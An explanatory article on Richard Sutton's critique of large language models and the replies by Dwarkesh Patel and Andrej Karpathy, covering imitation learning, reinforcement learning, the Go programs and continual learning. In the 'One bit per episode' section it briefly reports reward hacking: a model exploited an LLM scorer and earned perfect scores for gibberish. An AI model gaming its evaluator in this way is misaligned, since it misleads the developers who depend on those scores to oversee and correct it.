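# Dwarkesh Patel's and Andrej Karpathy's written answers to Richard Sutton's critique of large language models

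## What Sutton argued and who answered

Large language models (LLMs), which power today's chatbots and coding agents, are neural networks trained first to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing, and then to act usefully. In September 2025 the computer scientist Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs are the wrong starting point for artificial intelligence because they imitate people and do not learn from experience. Within eight days of the interview, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Patel himself had each published a written answer. Each accepted some of Sutton's argument and rejected some of it.

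Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards. He shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for that work (ACM, 2025). Patel interviews researchers for the Dwarkesh Podcast and says he is not a researcher himself. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, ran AI at Tesla, returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left a year later to start an education company (Fortune, 2026). He joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026 (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*). In July, Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

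Patel's interview with Sutton, *Richard Sutton*, came out on 26 September 2025. Patel took the side of the LLM researchers, and the two men often disagreed about what the question was. Karpathy listened to the interview and posted *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) on his blog on 1 October, where he argued that language models are a different kind of mind from animals. Patel published his essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), on 4 October and also released it as an 11-minute narration on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He said he now understood Sutton's view much better than he had during the interview.

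### The vocabulary

An LLM handles text as tokens, each a word or part of one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. This lowers −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token xₜ. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of correction to examples of the desired output, such as good answers to questions. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation learning, or learning by copying recorded behaviour.

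In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) define reinforcement learning (RL) as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what brought the reward, without being shown a model answer. Developers now also train LLMs this way on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the results. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Given a mathematics problem, the model writes several attempts, the program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

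Much of the dispute also depends on the terms "prior" and "ground truth". A prior is what a learner already knows or tends to do before it starts learning from experience. Ground truth is what actually happens or is actually right, which one can use to check a prediction or an action. If someone new to a city expects dry summers because they read about them in a guidebook, that expectation is a prior, and the actual weather in July is the ground truth.

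### The bitter lesson

Both answers to Sutton draw on *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay he wrote six years earlier. In it, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation win in the end, and by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Researchers plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, which makes building in their own knowledge of the problem one of the few ways to improve a system. But shortly after a typical project ends, far more computing power becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes their system.

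Sutton gave four cases. In 1997, a computer using massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, when programs added learning from self-play to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed features. He wrote that human knowledge always helped at first and later held progress back. Using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to", he wrote, partly because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and partly because researchers grow attached to their approach.

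Karpathy says the essay became "a bit of biblical text" among LLM researchers. They ask whether a new idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from added computation, and they assume that LLMs are. They base this on the scaling laws, measured curves that show performance improving steadily as computation grows. The essay's wording partly supports them. Sutton counted deep learning for speech, with its "huge training sets", among the successes, and pretraining text is also a training set. LLMs also contain little "human knowledge" if the term means rules that researchers write into a system.

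Sutton counts the text that LLMs are trained on as human knowledge. He told Patel that it was "an interesting question" whether LLMs are a case of the bitter lesson, because they scale with computation up to the limits of the internet but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as earlier systems overtook those built on human knowledge of chess and phonemes. He kept this view in a 2026 conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he called LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the lesson because they had allowed an enormous increase in scale but the finite supply of human text would eventually hold them back.

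### Sutton's case in five premises

Most of Sutton's case rests on five premises. He did not present it to Patel as a list, and he made some of it only in response to questions.

1. LLMs model what people say, not what will happen. A world model, in Sutton's sense, enables a system to predict events, whereas an LLM mimics "things that have a model of the world: people". Patel objected that anyone can ask an LLM how a user will probably respond and get an answer. Sutton agreed, but he did not count the answer as a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model will not change if the user responds differently. Patel then suggested that next-token prediction is literally a prediction about what comes next. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it an action, and that the world's response to the action is another matter.

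2. LLMs have no goal, so there is no right answer for them to learn from. Sutton likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Patel proposed next-token prediction as the goal, and Sutton rejected it because predicting tokens does not influence them. In RL the right action is the one that brings reward, so people can give the system a hint about it and experience can then test the hint. Without a goal there is no ground truth, and without ground truth, he argued, nothing counts as a prior, since a prior is an initial belief about the truth. That was his reply to Patel's suggestion that pretraining gives a model a good prior for later RL. Patel also brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he set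 mathematics apart as something closer to planning. The consequences of actions in the physical world are things a system has to learn.

3. Supervised learning does not occur in nature. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes about, and nobody shows them the correct movement. Animals, Sutton said, learn by prediction and by trial and error. Patel countered with school, and then with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as Arctic seal hunting, which involve so many steps that no individual could reason them out and each generation has to imitate its elders. Sutton said that he saw this the same way, but that it was "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning", and that formal schooling was an exception on which nobody should base a theory. He put the point more exactly to Sequoia Capital: a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but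 cannot supply the muscle movements that pronounce the word.

4. LLMs do not learn during use. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, whatever users tell the model. Sutton's reason for thinking this fatal is what he and his colleagues call the big world hypothesis: the world is so much larger than any agent that nobody can teach the agent everything in advance. People become useful in a job by learning the peculiarities of their own clients and colleagues. An LLM can hold such details only in its context window, the limited stretch of text that it can take in at once, and Sutton wants them to go into the weights. The usual term for learning that goes on during use and lasts is continual learning. Sutton finds the adjective redundant.

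5. Human data is finite, and methods that rest on human knowledge have always been losers in the long run. Patel asked why one could not begin with an LLM and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton conceded the principle: "There's never any reason why that has to be bad." His objection was historical, that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad", and he offered a guess at the cause, which is that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. The two men also discussed the Go programs AlphaGo, which started from records of human games, and AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself and was the stronger player. Sutton put the improvement down to the absence of human knowledge. Later in the conversation he called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of history, which need not apply to the next 70.

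Sutton also criticised deep learning as a whole. He argued that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but nothing in it favours a solution that generalises well to new situations. When neural networks do generalise well, he credited researchers who had tinkered until they found something that worked. He did not accept LLMs' successes in mathematics as counterevidence, because nobody really knows what information the models had already absorbed.

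### The agent he would build instead

Sutton calls his alternative the experiential paradigm. In it, an agent experiences a single lifelong stream of sensation, action and reward, and intelligence consists in changing its actions to get more reward. The agent's knowledge is also about this stream, such as what will happen if it takes a certain action or which events tend to follow others, so it can continually check that knowledge against what happens next. The paradigm does not specify a particular reward. In Patel's interview, Sutton's examples were winning for a chess player, getting nuts for a squirrel, and pleasure and the avoidance of pain for animals in general. He would also add a reward for improving the agent's understanding of its environment.

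Sutton's agent has four parts, a design he had earlier proposed as common ground between several disciplines (Sutton (2022), *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*). Perception forms the agent's sense of its current situation, and the policy selects an action for that situation. The value function produces a number for how well things are going, and the transition model predicts the results of the agent's actions.

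Patel wondered how such an agent could work towards something as distant as the sale of a start-up, where the reward may come once in ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, a method he invented, in which changes in the value function stand in for the final reward. A chess player who captures a piece now expects to win, and the rise in that expectation immediately reinforces the capture. In the standard notation, an agent that moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r computes

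δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the value function and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If δ is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the agent becomes more likely to act that way again.

Patel also doubted that reward carries enough information to teach an employee everything a job requires. Sutton replied that an agent's transition model learns from every sensation and only in small part from reward. The model covers physics and more abstract matters, such as how to travel from California to Edmonton. He added that not every agent would have to start as an infant, because developers could copy what one agent had learned into the next. He expected this copying to matter much more than anything agents might learn from people.

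Sutton had sounded more hopeful about LLMs a few months before. Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that the move from learning from human data to learning from experience might already have begun, even for language models. Their example was AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through RL.

### Patel's restatement

Patel twice tried to state Sutton's position in its strongest form. In the three-sentence version he published with the interview, LLMs cannot learn on the job, so continual learning will need a new architecture, which will make the special training phase, and current LLMs with it, obsolete. In his October essay, he reached the same conclusion through an argument about computation. He now read the bitter lesson as recommending techniques that get the most out of computation as the amount grows, rather than simply using as much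 computation as possible.

LLMs do badly by that standard, and Patel added an argument that Sutton had not made in the interview. Most of an LLM's computation goes into running it for users, and the model learns nothing from this. Training is also wasteful, since a model usually needs the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience.

Patel also answered the objection that RLVR already lets LLMs learn from experience. People build the training environments and decide which skills they should teach. Patel called these environments "human furnished playgrounds", and on this view even the RL stage draws on human data, which is hard to increase. To show how much such a model depends on human concepts, he suggested that an LLM trained on everything written up to 1900 would probably not come up with relativity.

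In his restatement, Patel left out two of Sutton's premises: that LLMs have no goal and that supervised learning does not occur in nature. He omitted them although the two men had spent much of their first twenty minutes discussing them.

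## Patel's argument that imitation prepares a model for reinforcement learning

In his written reply, Patel calls imitation learning "continuous with and complementary to RL". By "complementary" he means that a model will gain more from RL if it has first learned to imitate people. "Continuous" is a stronger claim, because it makes imitation itself a form of RL. He needs only the weaker claim to reject Sutton's view that LLMs are the wrong place to begin.

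### Why RL needs some early successes

RLVR usually rewards only a finished answer that passes the check, so a model that never produces a correct answer gives training nothing to reinforce. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It will finish the task with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion attempts. If imitation has raised its success rate at each step to 80%, the probability is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about once in nine attempts. A developer who samples 64 attempts can then expect about seven successes.

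Patel's evidence that this has worked is that LLMs trained further with RL have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and have written entire working applications. Both results can be checked against ground truth, by whether the solution is correct and whether the application has the requested features. He says nobody yet knows how to train a model to do either by RL from scratch. He does not think it matters whether the starting point is called a world model or a model of humans, as long as it helps the system start learning from ground truth. He compares objecting to that starting point to telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because they will serve it cold.

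Sutton's temporal difference learning does not remove the difficulty by itself. If the agent has never received a reward and its value function is zero everywhere, δ is zero after every action and can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. His agent would still learn about its environment before its first reward, because its transition model learns from every sensation.

The arithmetic also depends on rewarding only the end of the task. If a checker confirmed each step before the model went on, the model with a 10% chance per step would need about ten tries at each, or a hundred in all. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) proved for a simplified language model that, with rewards only for final answers, going beyond what the pretrained model can already produce may take a number of reward checks that grows exponentially with the length of the answer.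 Rewarding each step avoids this exponential growth but requires a checker that can judge unfinished work.

### How far RL depends on the pretrained model

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tried to teach models to produce one exact line from a film. When they rewarded only the complete line, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. When they gave partial credit for coming close, RL could teach behaviour that the original model almost never showed. This counts against any claim that RL can only strengthen what pretraining supplied. But people had put their own knowledge into these rewards. A program could measure closeness to the line only because somebody had given it the line,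 and for a mathematics problem, the researchers based the partial credit on five intermediate results from the correct solution.

A model that can perform every step of a task may still fail to learn the whole task through RL. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, then asked for sequences of two to four operations. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. After RL, two of the three still solved none. The third reached 48% because, according to its training records, it could already solve a few of the training problems (6 of 2,000) before RL began. Training one of the failed models on 300 worked examples of combined operations raised its success rate to 19%, and RL then raised it to 87%. These were toy tasks, but the results are consistent with the view that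 RL needs at least a few complete successes and that a small amount of imitation can provide them.

Pretraining can also give RL a useful starting point early on. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied RL to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2% to 18%, although some repeat runs at that stage failed to improve. On harder problems, pretraining on an extra 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text made RL much more effective, while a model four times as large gained no more from RL than the original. These results are good evidence for Patel's claim that imitation prepares a model for RL. They also support Sutton's complaint that large language models depend on human data,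 since RL worked better on the harder problems after the model was trained on more text.

Researchers still disagree about whether RL adds new abilities or makes a model succeed more often at what it could already do occasionally. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a pretrained model with its RL-trained version on 120 competition problems. RL had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the pretrained model write the solutions, but used the RL-trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the pretrained model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% on its own. The pretrained model evidently had most of the ability already. But the substitutions also nearly doubled the length of the solutions, so changing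 a few tokens can change behaviour a lot.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites contrary work, ProRL, arguing that prolonged RL lets a model solve some problems that the pretrained model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the usual order of training explains part of the disagreement. When they applied RL directly to a pretrained model, the number of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts increased. When they did supervised fine-tuning first, RL reduced that number.

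Neither side of this dispute offers much support for skipping imitation. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) presents a theory in which later training succeeds if, and only if, the pretrained model gives enough probability to good answers. The film-line experiment showed that "only if" is too strong when partial success is rewarded. But the evidence supports Patel's weaker claim well for the rewards that RLVR normally uses.

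### Fossil fuels and the Go programs

Sutton can accept all of this and still expect imitation to lose in the long run. Patel answers with an analogy from a talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who compared pretraining data to fossil fuels. The supply is finite, but civilisation needed a cheap and plentiful fuel to get from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants.

The analogy addresses the objection that human text will run out. It is a weaker response to Sutton's other worry, that people get locked into methods based on human knowledge, because an economy built on coal may be slow to give it up. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, made the commercial version of this lock-in argument to Sequoia Capital. He said that a new kind of learning algorithm will perform worse before it performs better, and that the big laboratories are too tied to their products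 to accept that.

Patel uses Go as a historical example. He points out that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it started from human games, and he concludes that human data is not necessarily harmful but stops helping much at sufficient scale. He adds that AlphaZero used far more computation than AlphaGo.

The published results mostly support him. AlphaGo, which began by imitating human moves and then improved through self-play, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, beat that version 100–0 after three days of training. The researchers also trained a similar network on human games alone. It predicted expert moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught network beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

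This last comparison sets pure imitation against pure RL, whereas Patel proposes imitation followed by RL. AlphaGo Master is a closer test, because it started from human games and then used the same RL method as AlphaGo Zero. Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, but lost 89–11 to a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days. Master also used hand-designed features, so the score does not isolate the effect of the human games. Still, the results partly support both Patel and Sutton, since Master started from imitation and became far better than any person, but AlphaGo Zero became better still without it.

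Patel's remark about computation holds for training. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained the original AlphaGo's networks on 50 graphics processors (*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate practice games for AlphaZero (*A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*). During play, however, AlphaGo Zero needed 4 such chips, compared with 48 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

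Go also differs from most tasks people want LLMs to do. One player wins each game, so even random self-play always produces a reward, whereas a program that types random characters will practically never produce a working application. AlphaZero could do without a prior because Go supplied early successes, so its victory is weak evidence about tasks where they are missing.

A learner that starts by imitating a teacher can also surpass it. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained small language agents from random weights, first to imitate successful runs by much larger LLMs and then with RL. In the survival game Crafter, the agents reached an average of 14.3 achievements per episode during RL, against 12 for the model they had imitated. They also surpassed their teacher on household tasks, but finished slightly below it in a simulated shop, at 67.2% against 70%.

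### Seal hunters and squirrels

Patel also appeals to human history. In his interview with Sutton, he cited Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunters, who copy their elders and perhaps make small adjustments, so that knowledge accumulates over generations. In his essay, he extends the point to language, law and the technology in a phone, noting that the people who use these things invented almost none of them. He thinks this process resembles imitation learning more than RL from scratch.

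Sutton replied that such learning is a small addition to trial and error, because he sees people as animals first. Earlier in the conversation, Patel had argued that no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, and Sutton had answered that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. They were partly trying to explain different things, since Sutton wanted the mechanism that people share with other animals and Patel wanted whatever makes people capable of so much more.

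Culture shows how valuable inherited knowledge can be, but it is weaker evidence for the way LLMs inherit it. An apprentice who watches a hunter sees what happens but must still discover which movements of his own arms will reproduce it. An LLM reads and writes in the same medium, so each recorded token is also an exact example of the action the model should take. Patel concedes that people do not learn from their culture by predicting tokens, but adds that they do not collect a well-defined numerical reward either. He suggests that supervised learning may be to cultural learning what planes are to birds.

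At Sequoia Capital, Javed said that in the experiential paradigm, exposure to human culture would be part of an agent's experience, and the agent should learn from it. There is therefore little disagreement about whether machines should use what people know. The remaining dispute is over whether they should receive it as examples to copy or find it in the world and test it.

### Imitation as RL one token at a time

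Patel's stronger claim is that "imitation learning is just short horizon RL", with an episode one token long. In his account, the model guesses the next token and is rewarded according to how well it predicted it.

Let π(a) be the probability that the model gives to token a, and let a* be the token that actually comes next in the text. Give the model a reward of 1 if it picks a* and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is then π(a*). RL changes the weights in the direction that increases this quantity, which is its gradient:

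∇π(a*) = π(a*) ∇log π(a*).

The equality follows from the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇log π = ∇π/π. Imitation learning increases log π(a*) instead, so its gradient is simply

∇log π(a*).

The imitation and RL updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. If the model gives the recorded token a probability of 0.01, the RL gradient is one hundredth of the imitation gradient. RL would also normally have to sample the token before rewarding it, which would happen on average once in a hundred tries, whereas imitation supplies it every time. This gives imitation a large advantage for an untrained model, which assigns each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 a probability of roughly 0.00001.

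*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the two gradients identical by changing the reward. If the reward for the recorded token is 1/π(a*) instead of 1, the factor π(a*) cancels, leaving the ordinary imitation learning gradient. In this reading, imitation is RL with an unusual reward that is largest for the right answers to which the model gave the lowest probability.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) that this reward is a defect of supervised fine-tuning, because rare tokens in the examples can cause very large updates. They multiplied each token's update by the token's probability, which restores the reward to 1. On five mathematics benchmarks, ordinary fine-tuning raised one small model's average score from 15.9% to 18.0%, while their version raised it to 31.6%. The difference in update size that remains in the derivation therefore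 matters in practice, at least for a model that already has a good prior.

*One-Token Rollout* (2025) implements Patel's description almost literally. At each position in the training text, the method samples candidate tokens from the model and uses the text to reward them.

The equivalence holds for a single token but not for a sequence of them. Suppose the training text says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and the model would have said Sydney. Training corrects the prediction, but the model then predicts the next word from the text with "Canberra" in it, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Li, He and colleagues (2026) make this qualification in their own version of the derivation, in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. They note that the choice of each token can be rewritten as RL, but the preceding text still comes from the recorded examples. *Proximal Supervised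 Fine-Tuning* (2025) draws the same contrast between examples from a fixed dataset and sequences that a model generates as it interacts with an environment.

Sutton does not count next-token prediction as a goal because predicting tokens does not influence them. In a one-token episode, an action has no later consequences, so the learner never has to give up something now for a better result later, or work out which of many earlier actions caused a success. Methods such as temporal difference learning exist to solve those problems. Patel's identity therefore holds for the update but not for the situation in which the model learns.

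RLVR restores some of what is missing, because each token the model writes becomes part of the text it must continue. But, as Clay and colleagues note, the environment only appends the token, and the reward comes at the end. An agent that searches a shop or asks a user a question is closer to the situation Sutton has in mind, because its words change what it sees next.

### World models and the mathematics of 2026

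Patel grants that nobody trains LLMs specifically to model how their actions will affect the world. He still thinks they have a deep representation of the world, because predicting text rewards them for developing one, and he cites how flexibly they teach him biology and history. In his view, people who deny that this is a world model are defining the term by the process that supposedly produces one instead of by what the system can do. Much of the argument, though, is about which ability counts as a world model. Sutton means the ability to predict what will happen and to change when the prediction fails. An LLM might explain the physics of a bicycle very well but not learn from falling off one.

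Patel's example of an LLM trained on everything written up to 1900, which he offered on Sutton's behalf, does not settle whether imitation prepares a model for RL. If the model failed to produce relativity, that would show a limit of imitation alone, while Patel is defending imitation followed by RL. Almost every physicist alive in 1900 would have failed too. Discussing Einstein with Sequoia Capital, Javed described a paradigm shift as the work of someone who has accumulated existing knowledge and then builds new abstractions from experience. He thinks current systems lack the second ability, but his account also begins with inherited knowledge, which Patel wants pretraining to supply.

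AI models have since been tested on harder mathematics than the Olympiad's. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 of its AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Wherever the method came from, the problem was still open, so the agents could not simply have copied an existing proof.

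The result strengthens Patel's case that systems that start from human text can go beyond it. It does not refute Sutton, who had set mathematics apart in the 2025 interview as closer to planning. He explained the distinction further to Sequoia Capital. In Go, the rules determine what each move will do, and in a formal proof, the proof-checking program Lean determines what follows from each step. An agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions, and Sutton said the field had no example of a system that learned a model of those consequences and then planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions. A proof about fluid flow does not show whether a system can do this.

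Sutton was more conciliatory about prior knowledge in 2026 than he had been with Patel. He said that AlphaZero's success had made him feel vindicated, but that it "could have gone either way", because prior knowledge can help. What a mind has learned becomes its prior knowledge for whatever it learns next. He thought that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", although in practice they had been enemies, and people who loved existing knowledge had tended to dismiss learning.

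## What Patel grants Sutton: learning on the job, sample efficiency and human data

Near the end of his October 2025 essay, Patel accepts that Sutton has found "genuine basic gaps" in LLMs. The models do not learn continually, they need far more examples than people do, and they depend on human data that will run out. Patel thinks the field barely notices these gaps because every current model has them, whereas Sutton has decades of perspective.

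Patel had already raised continual learning as a problem almost four months before the Sutton interview came out. On 2 June 2025, he published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* on his Dwarkesh Podcast site, with the subtitle "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

### Context, notes and weights

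Suppose an LLM assistant drafts articles for a magazine editor who has strong opinions about openings. Her corrections stay in the context window during a session, so later drafts come closer to what she wants. This is in-context learning, and it ends with the session. The assistant can also save notes, such as "never open with a question", and load them the next morning, but they hold only the part of her taste that someone has put into words. With a lasting change to the model's weights, its first draft of a new article would suit her even with nothing about her in the context window.

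Karpathy regards in-context learning and saved notes as a kind of learning, but Sutton does not. When an interviewer at Sequoia Capital told him in 2026 that chatbots store memories about her and learn in context, he answered, "Their weights never change." Javed explained that new context changes the model's input, but how the model responds to such inputs was learned during training and doesn't change. He contrasted this with people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet.

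Patel's position lies between these two. He points out that in-context learning emerged without anyone designing it, because training rewarded models for handling long sequences. He thinks models might learn to be just as flexible over longer periods if information could pass from one context window to the next. He has less faith in models passing on what they learn through written notes. In his June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he compares this to a saxophone class in which one student tries the instrument, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to another student who has never played.

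### Whether a longer context would be enough

Many people at the AI laboratories expect models to learn on the job without changes to their weights, and Patel sets out their case in the June essay. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become productive. If the context window could hold six months of work, the model could learn the job in context. Inefficient training would then matter little, because a developer pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

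Patel objects that this takes too much memory. For every token in the window, a model stores intermediate results that it will need later. In Llama 3 70B, these take up 320 kilobytes per token. The model's weights occupy about 140 gigabytes, so the stored context outgrows them after roughly 430,000 tokens. In *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*, O'Neill and Partridge (2026) conclude from the same growth that a system that learns continuously has to move information into its weights. Patel calculates that Llama's weights hold about 0.075 bits per token of training text, 35 million times less than the context holds per token. He thinks people benefit from similar compression, since they get better at a job by remembering a few lessons rather than everything that happened.

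The memory argument is not decisive, because engineers keep finding ways to shrink the stored context, and Patel himself doubts that architecture is the main obstacle. He also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when used with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks does not fully prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

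### One bit per episode

Changing the weights does not solve the problem if each experience teaches the model very little. Patel says that an LLM trained by RL on final outcomes learns "on the order of one bit per episode", and an episode can be tens of thousands of tokens long. If the model passes a task with probability p, the result of one attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

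bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 it is only 0.08 bits, because a failure that was 99% certain tells the model almost nothing. Over an episode of 20,000 tokens, even the full bit comes to 0.00005 bits per token. In imitation learning, by contrast, a single recorded token to which the model had given a probability of 1% carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

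Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a model that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem and learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic error. Longer tasks make this worse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that pass-or-fail tasks at the limit of a model's abilities can yield less than one bit of information per million tokens.

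These figures are upper limits on the amount of information in the reward, not measures of its usefulness. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, made this point in a discussion that Patel published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning makes a model match every token of an example, including the many that do not matter, while a pass or fail carries only the signal that matters. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the discussion, 张 gives this as part of his explanation of why RL has worked better than people expected.

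Sutton proposed to address this shortage with his agent's value function and transition model. Patel agrees that animals must learn from what they observe as well as from reward. The nearest equivalent for an LLM would be to fine-tune it on every token it observes, but researchers have told him that the simplest version of this works badly.

Karpathy is sceptical about judging intermediate steps, which is what a value function does. He told Patel in an October 2025 interview that when developers use an LLM to score partial work, the model in training learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. In one case, a model received perfect scores for solutions that trailed off into gibberish. Sutton's value function is partly protected against this because later rewards correct its estimates. But those corrections are rare in a job where success takes months to show.

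### Fine-tuning as a tool

Patel proposes making supervised fine-tuning a tool that the model can call, much as it calls a search engine. RL would reward the model for solving problems too large for its context window, so it would learn what to teach itself. The magazine assistant might turn a week of corrections into training examples and fine-tune itself on them. If the next week's drafts needed fewer changes, RL would reinforce that choice of examples. Patel says he is agnostic about such techniques but would not be surprised if they "basically replicate continual learning".

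Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had already tested a similar idea in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). They gave a model with 7 billion weights a passage of text and asked it to write out the passage's implications. They fine-tuned the model on what it had written, then asked it questions about the passage without showing the passage again. They used its accuracy as the reward. Over two rounds of 50 passages, RL trained the model to write implications that it learned more from.

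The unmodified model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on the passage itself raised the score only to 33.5%. Fine-tuning on implications the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7% before RL and 47.0% after, slightly above the 46.3% from implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. RL raised the share of choices that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%, although the researchers had selected puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings.

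This method, SEAL, shows that a model can learn to teach itself better. But it depended on a ready-made set of questions for each passage, which is seldom available in real work. Each trial also took 30 to 45 seconds, because the researchers had to fine-tune and test a model to calculate a single reward.

By June 2026 Patel was more interested in on-policy self-distillation, which needs no questions or checker. It uses two copies of the same model. One, the teacher, can see the record c of a long session, such as the editor's week of corrections. The other, the student, cannot. The student writes a response y to a new task x, and training reduces

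Σₜ D( p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), q(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

where p and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token and D measures how far apart they are. The student gradually comes to write as if it had seen the record. It also gets a correction at every token, which avoids the one-bit limit.

### Forgetting

Both methods have to work many times in a row, but neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues found that SEAL's performance on earlier passages gradually declined as the model repeatedly edited itself.

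The decline was much steeper in a longer test. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, used SEAL's procedure to train a model on 100 passages, after which it correctly answered only 1.3% of the questions on earlier passages. Their own method, which taught the model to choose which layers to update and penalised it for forgetting, raised the figure to 20.5%. But a model that hadn't been trained on the passages scored 28.2%, so even the better method did worse on old material than no training at all. Always updating the last ten layers gave 20.1%, almost the same as letting the model choose.

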